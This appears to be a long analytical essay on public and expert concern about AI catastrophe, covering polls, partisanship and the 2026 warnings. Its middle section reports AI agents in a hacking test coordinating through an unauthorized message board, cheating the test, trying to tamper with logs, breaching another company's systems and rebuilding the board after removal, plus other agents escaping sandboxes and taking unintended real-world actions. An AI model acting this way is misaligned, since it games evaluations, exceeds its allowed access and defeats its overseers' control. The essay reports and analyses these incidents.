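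AI also ranks below several other threats in polls about human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes in August 2025, the most common choices were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent). Even among dangers from AI, extinction is far from the top concern. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63 percent were very concerned about deepfakes and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs, but only 18 percent about the end of the human race.

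The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, shows the sharpest contrast between expecting catastrophe and treating AI as a priority. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but just 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and did. That means roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. These estimates rely on rounded figures, but expecting extinction seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter prioritizes AI.

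One reason may be that these voters, like some of the AI researchers who named other worries first, expect extinction only in the distant future. Another may be that respondents can favour a pause without having to give up a cheaper product, vote against a preferred candidate or defend the opinion to a colleague.

Such opinions can also stay the same for years, because people have no reason to reconsider an opinion that has no consequences for them. The total can even be steady while individuals constantly change their minds. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, 200 might always be concerned and 300 never, while the other 500 have no settled view and say yes half the time. Every poll of this group would find about 450 concerned people, or 45 percent, yet around 250 of the undecided would give a different answer from one poll to the next. The stable figures since 2023 are equally compatible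 with a public like this and one that has firm views.

Politicians risk little by ignoring opinions like these. In the same YouGov survey, 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but an official who ignores them loses votes only among people who care more about AI than about prices or immigration. A company that a bill would directly affect has a much stronger motive to act, and it can follow every amendment. Public support would probably also shrink if voters had to consider what they might give up. In *Politico*'s poll, people chose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Forty-eight percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Pausing had a clear lead, but its 48 percent was well below Quinnipiac's 77 percent, though the questions also differed in other ways.

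Weak opinions can strengthen quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had long shown that most people opposed overturning *Roe*, but they did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans until after it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. The Argument conducted its poll before the July incidents, so the 6 percent figure may already be out of date.

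### Is worry becoming partisan?

In August 2023 the parties hardly differed on whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a YouGov poll of registered voters that month, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought it could (WIOD's *Poll*, 2023). On Pew's broader question about AI in daily life, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. The Republican figure then fell 9 points in two years, to 50 percent in June 2025, compared with 51 percent of Democrats (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). A year later it was 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. Pew's national total stayed within 2 points throughout, even though Democrats had become the more worried party.

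The political split now extends to concern about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. In the same month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The party gap on the speed of AI development was 10 points in the January Fox poll and 22 to 27 points in the three autumn polls that give party figures, though differences in question wording could explain part of the increase.

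A party split does not prove that voters are following their leaders. Conservatives did not become less worried, as they should have if Republicans simply took their opinion from Donald Trump, who dismisses the danger and rejected a slowdown in September. In a *Politico* poll, 60 percent of Trump's 2024 voters said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 44 percent wanted a pause. But conservatives might have become as alarmed as liberals after the summer's incidents if Trump had been less relaxed about the danger.

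People may also be reacting to who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Democrats who distrust the administration have reason to worry more about a technology it is supposed to control, even if they don't listen to Democratic politicians. If this explanation is right, a Democratic president would make Republicans more worried and Democrats less, and national concern might not change much overall.

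Party leaders have so far given voters rather muddled guidance. Republican populists oppose their party's Silicon Valley wing on AI, and 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). An NBC News poll reported in March 2026 found that voters did not think either party was handling AI well (Smith, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans surveyed in the summer of 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

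If the parties take clear and opposite sides, as they did on climate change, many voters would probably adopt their party's position. Suppose that conservatives are a third of American adults and that half of the conservatives who now worry about extinction stop worrying. The share of conservatives who worry would fall from 44 to 22 percent, and the national share would fall by about 7 points, as much as it fell between November 2023 and December 2024. This could happen without any change in AI itself, but liberals, who have been growing more worried, could easily offset the drop.

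## July to December 2026: the warnings return

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments still treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity. AI agents that OpenAI was testing later broke into another company's computers. By September, the heads of the largest AI companies were saying publicly that development was going too fast.

Some warnings came before the public knew about the break-in. In June Anthropic suggested that models might soon design and build their own successors, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. It wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a grim forecast the year before, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable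 than people, until 2040, as Axios first reported in *First look* (2026). Both arguments were about the speed of progress and did not depend on the break-in.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent". It did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

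OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked, according to the same report. The model behind most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

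OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. When the company wiped the message board and rebuilt the service behind it, agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these details from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. The panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

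Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from OpenAI's records. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent six days on the company's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. They wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access American air-crash investigators get. These restrictions are a fair reason for caution about the agents' motives, but they hardly affect the evidence that the breach happened, since Hugging Face had detected the attack and blamed an autonomous agent before OpenAI came forward.

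The breach surprised even specialists. One of the three investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot had said there was no evidence of AI escaping human control, a claim that was harder to make after the breach. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics had agreed that they would raise their estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe tenfold if a model was found to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Breaking into a company to learn about a test is some way short of that, but it ought to have made those sceptics at least somewhat more worried.

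After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In October the company described further unintended actions by Claude, including giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitting 20 visa forms on a government website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These incidents are closer to blunders than to a bid for power, but they show that OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents reached systems outside their tests.

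### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the last week of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

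Few people at the leading labs signed the 2023 pause letter, and at least 113 current and former employees backed the appeal to sign SB 1047. This list had about ten times as many names, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the employees also asked for less, calling only for the ability to slow down, and they did not mention extinction. Fortune (2026) found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", perhaps because of Washington's attitude to regulation.

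Some signatories explained why they had signed, and several described what they had seen at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI models can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests, including ExploitGym, in which AI agents had found and exploited real software flaws. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her even though she kept revising her predictions, but added that many prominent leaders had already supported the ability to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge, which was also the Center for AI Safety's aim for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

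Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it made OpenAI pause its own model training. He later said on a podcast that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. Pausing training is a real sacrifice for a company, so the pause is better evidence of worry than Altman's signature in 2023.

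### One week in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and he wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he added in a post (Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)).

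Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its methods for controlling AI, backed him that evening. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10 percent within a decade (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The two posts that Scribner and Shendruk link to were about 83 minutes apart, judging by their post numbers, which X assigns by time.

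Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and safety committee the next day (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)). He said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents this remark as support for Hubinger. Around the same time, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published an essay about AI agents that might earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond anyone's control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

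Within days, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its most capable models. He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic at the same level as employees. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman agreed and made the same promise, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but left the details open. By 14 September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several chief executives had "suddenly" begun calling for a slowdown and that China was calling the idea a Cold War tactic.

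Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. By early October, 22 scholars, including Hinton and Bengio, had warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, was closer than people imagined and might compress a year of progress into five weeks (DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026)).

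### What governments did by December

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Polls that month showed majorities worried about the pace. The Treasury had already made the same argument in reply to the labs: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A person could accept this argument about rivalry and still think the danger was large, and Amodei himself wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

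On 29 September Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have required outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted or criticized that bill, but all six companies have now voluntarily accepted a version of its audit requirement.

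The accord's name is little evidence of anyone's beliefs, because an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anyone who counts words in official documents, as Kraus did with "safety", will now find superintelligence mentioned often.

In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill cites the breach as an example and would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In Europe, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month because of their agents' intrusions.

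France had left catastrophic risk out of the statement from the summit it hosted in February 2025. On 9 November 2026, France, five other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

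Policymakers' attention to AI risk has therefore recovered strongly, but binding policy has changed little. Several of these steps were taken explicitly in response to the breach or the intrusions, whereas in 2023 governments had mostly warnings to go on.

### Which items were news and which were reactions?

The order in which people spoke in 2023 settled little, and their reasons were more useful. The second half of 2026 is easier to interpret because it had public incidents with known dates.

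| When | Event | New observation or statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence | Statement, made before the breach was public |
| 16 July to 26 August | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators describe the breach | New observation: one incident, three accounts |
| Late July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement, partly based on progress the signatories had seen themselves |
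| After 21 July | Anthropic finds four intrusions by Claude models | New observation, from a search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| 8–14 September | Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis speak | Statements, several in reply to one another |
| 21 September | UN panel's brief | Assessment of the incident at OpenAI |
| Early October | Warning by 22 scholars | Assessment of existing evidence |
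| October | Anthropic describes further unintended actions | New observation |
| November | METR reports on the acceleration of AI research | New observation: measured progress |
| November | Christiano and others revise their forecasts | Statements, prompted largely by METR's report |
| 18 November | Future of Life Institute condemns Anthropic | Statement about a company's conduct |

The new evidence had three sources: the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, the behaviour of Anthropic's agents, and measurements of how fast AI was improving. In 2023 there had been little evidence beyond the chatbots themselves. The three sources were not fully independent. Anthropic investigated its agents because of what OpenAI had found, METR both investigated the breach and published the November report, and the two companies build their models in similar ways. But the sources do not all depend on one company's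 account, and a mistake in one would leave most of the other evidence intact.

The November report is the clearest case of evidence changing people's views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), by the blogger who writes as thezvi, collects the reactions. Christiano, who had spoken of the "very near term" in September, now thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also noted many sceptics. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the most visible change was in when people expected advanced AI to arrive.

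Academics had some of the same evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay about an October meeting organized by the nonprofit FAR.AI, says academic researchers remain wary of predictions because earlier generations of the field promised too much. But it argues that AI already has so many abilities that these researchers hardly need to speculate, and that few can name a task AI surely won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at everything before long, yet seem to live exactly as they did before.

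*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. That may be right, but the result doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher can want a slower pace because of lost jobs or misinformation, which worried far more researchers than extinction did in the London survey of 2024. Answers to such questions also depend heavily on the wording, as the September polls of the American public showed. We therefore can't tell from this survey whether the summer's events changed researchers' minds.

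### Did people copy one another in September?

The September statements look more like a cascade than any other part of the sequence. Their immediate trigger was a colleague's resignation, and they began seven weeks after OpenAI admitted the breach and 13 days after the investigators' report. If the breach alone had moved the people who made them to speak, most would probably have done so in July, as the employees did.

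Coxon may not have persuaded them. Hubinger can hardly have formed his estimate in 83 minutes, and his words "we really do earnestly believe" sound like confirmation of a view his colleagues already shared. Christiano had worked on the subject for a decade. Amodei had previously put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and had signed the July statement. The way people spoke out that week is closer to the example of the ten researchers with different thresholds for speaking.

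The shared view may partly reflect how well these people know one another. Coxon had worked for both Altman and Amodei, Hubinger worked for Amodei, and Christiano had written an influential paper with Amodei in 2016. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and studied AI systems, thinks the beliefs that pervade the tech world explain much of what its members say about extinction. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October gathering of a few hundred researchers, executives, activists and journalists in Berkeley. Pariser found it warm and chatty on the surface, but underneath he sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic". A mood like that can raise everyone's estimate of the risk a little without anyone noticing.

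The formula for correlated opinions gives an idea of how much to discount these opinions. If the errors of the seven people in the table's September row have a correlation of 0.3, their opinions count as much as 2.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, the opinions of the 1,171 employees count as much as 3.3 independent ones. The correlation is again an assumption, but a low one would be hard to defend for a group this closely connected.

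Readers probably did not discount the warnings in this way. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts spread worldwide, and a person who saw two researchers, a board member and four chief executives say similar things in one week could easily have counted seven separate warnings. People who became worried that way are the most likely to relax again when the news coverage stops.

The people issuing warnings did not all agree, however. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for pursuing self-improving AI, two months after Amodei's call to slow down (Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed up for as much as $517 billion of computing power in eleven months,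 and the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Those commitments make sense only if development stays fast, which is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will slow down by itself. They also count against the idea that Amodei's warning was marketing, because investors who took his advice seriously would expect less growth.

### Fairy tales and hunches

Within a day or so of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He does think the breach was serious. In his view, OpenAI took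 an ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and released it into "poorly fenced digital wilds" because it was desperate to do well on a test. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such companies, and thinks they could avoid this harm by behaving more responsibly.

Newport's account of the breach is plausible, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report supports part of it, stating that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Several readers disputed his forecast. One pointed out that the best models scored at most 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. The reader also noted that agents from Meta and from the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped their sandboxes too, so recklessness at one or two eccentric companies can't be the whole explanation. Another reader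 thought Newport's case would have sounded more reasonable in 2024.

The recent record of forecasts also counts against his view. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd includes his own forecasts among the failures. Progress could still stop short of superintelligence, but a person who has repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did should be less sure that many key innovations are missing.

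Shendruk, a data journalist, writes that a *p(doom)* is "a hunch with a percent sign". The term is the industry's name for a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, she argues, but there is no record of extinctions caused by AI. In her view, averaging many p(doom) estimates only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number", and when a famous researcher gives one, the public is trusting the researcher's reputation. She also shares the earlier critics' worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, and points to more than 1,600 cases in a public database of AI incidents.

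Hinton agrees with Shendruk about the numbers. He put the chance at 10 to 20 percent in August and told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". We can still learn something about a person from their guess. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is useless for calculating insurance premiums, but someone who says 10 percent and stays in his job holds a different view from someone who says one in a million, and if he said 30 percent next year, we would know that something had alarmed him. Shendruk's point is strongest against comparing different people's figures, because they mean different things by "doom" and use different deadlines. She makes a mistake of this kind herself when she changes Hubinger's "next decade" to 2030.

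Her criticism also explains why the September statements prove little about risk estimates. Hubinger's figure made headlines because of who he was and where he worked. Many AI researchers had already given similar figures in the 2023 survey, though without his ten-year deadline. LeCun, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, still considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Neither he nor Hinton seems to have changed his view much.

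A third kind of criticism accepts most of what the worried side says about capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will determine how soon AI's effects arrive, and that AI is improving much more at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and a society that can absorb shocks, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

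This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth, because people have to adopt a technology before it affects either. It applies less well to the breach. OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test, using a model that no customer had ever used, so slow adoption offered no protection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from slow institutions, arguing that if AI research speeds up and society does not, the gap itself becomes dangerous. The paper also admits to a lot of uncertainty and recommends preparing society to adapt, so the two sides are closer on policy than in their forecasts.

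### A recovery that followed evidence

If the concern of 2023 had spread by imitation and ended when governments lost interest, it could easily have resumed by chance, so the return of the warnings is only weak evidence against this explanation. Their timing is stronger evidence. If the warnings had been equally likely to return in any of the 20 months from the Paris summit to September 2026, the chance of their returning in the two months after the breach became public would have been only one in ten, though the calls in June and early July weaken this evidence a little. The simple explanation, that slight contrary news ends the concern for good, fits the evidence even less well, because more than a thousand signatures from inside the companies followed two years of vetoes, new names and dismissive speeches.

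An incident can also start a cascade. A few people may have reacted to the breach, and the rest to those few. If so, the concern rests on better evidence than in 2023, but more people share it than have examined that evidence. The LEAP panel may eventually help show whether this happened, because its members estimated the risk of catastrophe a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If they answer the same questions again, their written reasons should show whether they are reacting to the incidents or to what prominent people said in September.

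## What could make concern fall from here

The concern that returned in 2026 could fade again, even without good news about AI. Social scientists have two well-known accounts of how public worry about a danger rises and falls. In one, worry fades because people lose interest, and in the other it fades because they no longer hear others talking about the danger.

### Boredom and silence

The American economist Anthony Downs described the *issue-attention cycle* in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). A problem may be serious for years while only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event frightens the public, and people expect a quick solution. Gradually they learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it and some get bored, until a newer problem draws their attention.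 But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually outlast it, so the problem still gets more attention than it did at the start.

Policymakers' attention has followed this course fairly closely since 2023. Alarm gave way to disputes about the cost of regulation and then to the loss of interest at the Paris summit, though Britain's institute kept testing models. The public fits the pattern less well because few voters have ranked AI among their main issues, so they had little interest to lose.

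Downs expected the cycle for problems that hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or no longer, exciting. No AI catastrophe has hurt anyone yet, and plenty of people benefit from AI. But the subject is unlikely to become dull while AI systems keep doing unexpected things. Downs recalls that Americans lost interest in the causes of the 1960s race riots once the riots were no longer on television every night. If he is right, interest in AI catastrophe will last about as long as journalists have incidents like the Hugging Face breach to report.

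He also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. That is doubtful for AI, since the models of 2026 can do more damage than those of 2023. The public could therefore be losing interest out of boredom while the danger grows.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on what people say to one another. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. Each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to call to mind, and so makes it seem more plausible. Some people repeat it because they assume that others know something, as in an information cascade. Others repeat it to protect their reputation, or just to avoid explaining why they disagree.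 An *availability cascade* combines the two motives, and a striking event usually sets it off.

Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where people discovered buried chemical waste in the 1970s. At first she thinks the press and her neighbours are overreacting. As sceptical neighbours and articles become rarer, she wonders whether she has missed something obvious, and eventually she joins in. Beliefs that spread through such cascades can be fragile, but Kuran and Sunstein also write that mistaken ones may last indefinitely. Their account is therefore better at explaining a sudden change than at predicting when one will come.

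Kuran and Sunstein add in a footnote that the same process can suppress worry about a serious danger. If talk of AI catastrophe came to seem hysterical or unpatriotic, worried people would go quiet, and others would hear less about the danger and start to think it less likely. In the earlier example of ten researchers with different thresholds for speaking, silence left everyone's opinion unchanged. Kuran and Sunstein expect long silence to change opinions too, because people who depend on public discussion eventually stop having doubts that nobody expresses.

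The two accounts therefore suggest different early signs. If Downs is right, attention will fall first, while people asked about the risk will give much the same answers as before. Worried people will instead become more careful about what they say, and to whom, if Kuran and Sunstein are right. They describe a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters. An AI researcher could easily do the same, so it is worth comparing what the same person says to different audiences.

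### American concern about climate change

Public worry about climate change in the United States fell sharply after about 2008, although scientists did not change their minds. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard site that summarizes research for reporters. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the share fell further, to 25 percent in 2011, but had recovered to 45 percent by 2017 and was 44 percent in March 2026.

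News coverage followed a similar path. It peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had fallen to about its 2002 level by 2012, according to an interview the sociologist Robert Brulle gave that year, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). The public may have worried less because it read less about the subject.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) found that this was only part of the explanation. It combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of concern, and compared that measure with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, the economy and the behaviour of politicians. Politicians and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it mostly reflected the other two. Scientific information had hardly any effect, and extreme weather had none. In Congress, Democrats' statements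 raised concern the most and Republicans' votes lowered it the most, according to The Journalist's Resource.

Brulle and his colleagues had only nine years of quarterly data, or 36 data points, which is not much for testing so many possible causes. When they added the previous quarter's concern to their model, none of the effects remained statistically significant. They argue that this check is misleading for data like theirs, and they may be right, but their result is less secure than their summary suggests. Carmichael and Brulle's later study, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, which ran to 2013, found that weather did affect concern. It again found an effect of political leaders and none of scientific information.

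Other researchers also point to politicians. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls and an experiment with 3,000 Americans to study why Republicans had become more sceptical about climate science. They conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders who spoke up for it. This is compatible with the finding that Democratic statements raised concern overall, if those statements raised concern among Democrats and independents more than they lowered it among Republicans. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared views on global warming and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news closely were especially likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Their doubts therefore apparently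 came from what leaders said about the climate rather than from a general distrust of science.

The evidence that the recession lowered concern about climate change is mixed. Concern fell in states where unemployment rose, but that doesn't show that the people who lost income were the ones who stopped worrying. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) reports that the economy affected only people in the labour force, who have the most to gain or lose from it. Researchers who interviewed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found that people whose own finances or local economy had suffered were not noticeably more likely to stop believing in climate change. Belief fell as politicians changed what they were saying. This study followed the same people over time, so it deserves more weight than comparisons between states. Party politics probably did more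 than the recession to lower concern, although the two are hard to separate because a Democratic president was pushing for a climate law while unemployment was high.

The recovery in climate concern came from Democrats and independents. Gallup found that the average share of Democrats who worried a great deal rose from 49 percent in 2009–2016 to 69 percent in the years since, and the share of independents rose from 29 to 45 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 15 to 11 percent, and in 2026 it reached a record low of 6 percent. Policy has not tracked concern either. The Trump administration has been undoing its predecessors' climate measures while worry is near its record high, and Gallup suggests that the reversal may be one reason for the worry.

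This history is a useful precedent for public opinion but a poor one for expert opinion. Climate scientists agree because they have long records of measurements. AI researchers have never agreed nearly as much about catastrophe, so a politician who dismisses the danger can quote Yann LeCun, and experts' estimates could fall too. A collapse in AI investment would also change how fast AI develops, whereas a recession does not change how carbon dioxide traps heat. And AI can surprise people within weeks, while few Americans in 2010 could have noticed any warming since 2007.

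Concern about AI could also lose an unusually credible source if the heads of AI companies changed their minds or found it wiser to keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein observe that people discount reassurance from chemical manufacturers because it serves the manufacturers' interests. Warnings from AI executives are harder to discount, at least for listeners who do not regard them as marketing. Oil executives, by contrast, never led the warnings about climate change.

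### Six possible triggers

Each of the following could lower concern, but only some would give people a good reason to worry less.

| Trigger | What should fall first | Would evidence justify the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| A stall in AI progress | Risk estimates | Yes, if the stall lasts |
| A market crash | Policy salience | Only as far as the crash slows AI development |
| Years without incidents | Policy salience | Yes, if warning incidents are missing too |
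| A prominent recantation | Stated concern | Only if the reasons stand up |
| A partisan split | Policy, where the dismissive party governs | No |
| Penalties for speaking | Stated concern | No |

**A stall in AI progress** should lower experts' risk estimates, as the LEAP panel's answers imply. Estimates of the risk by an early date should fall most. Public statements would probably change later, because people who have signed warnings would wait to be sure.

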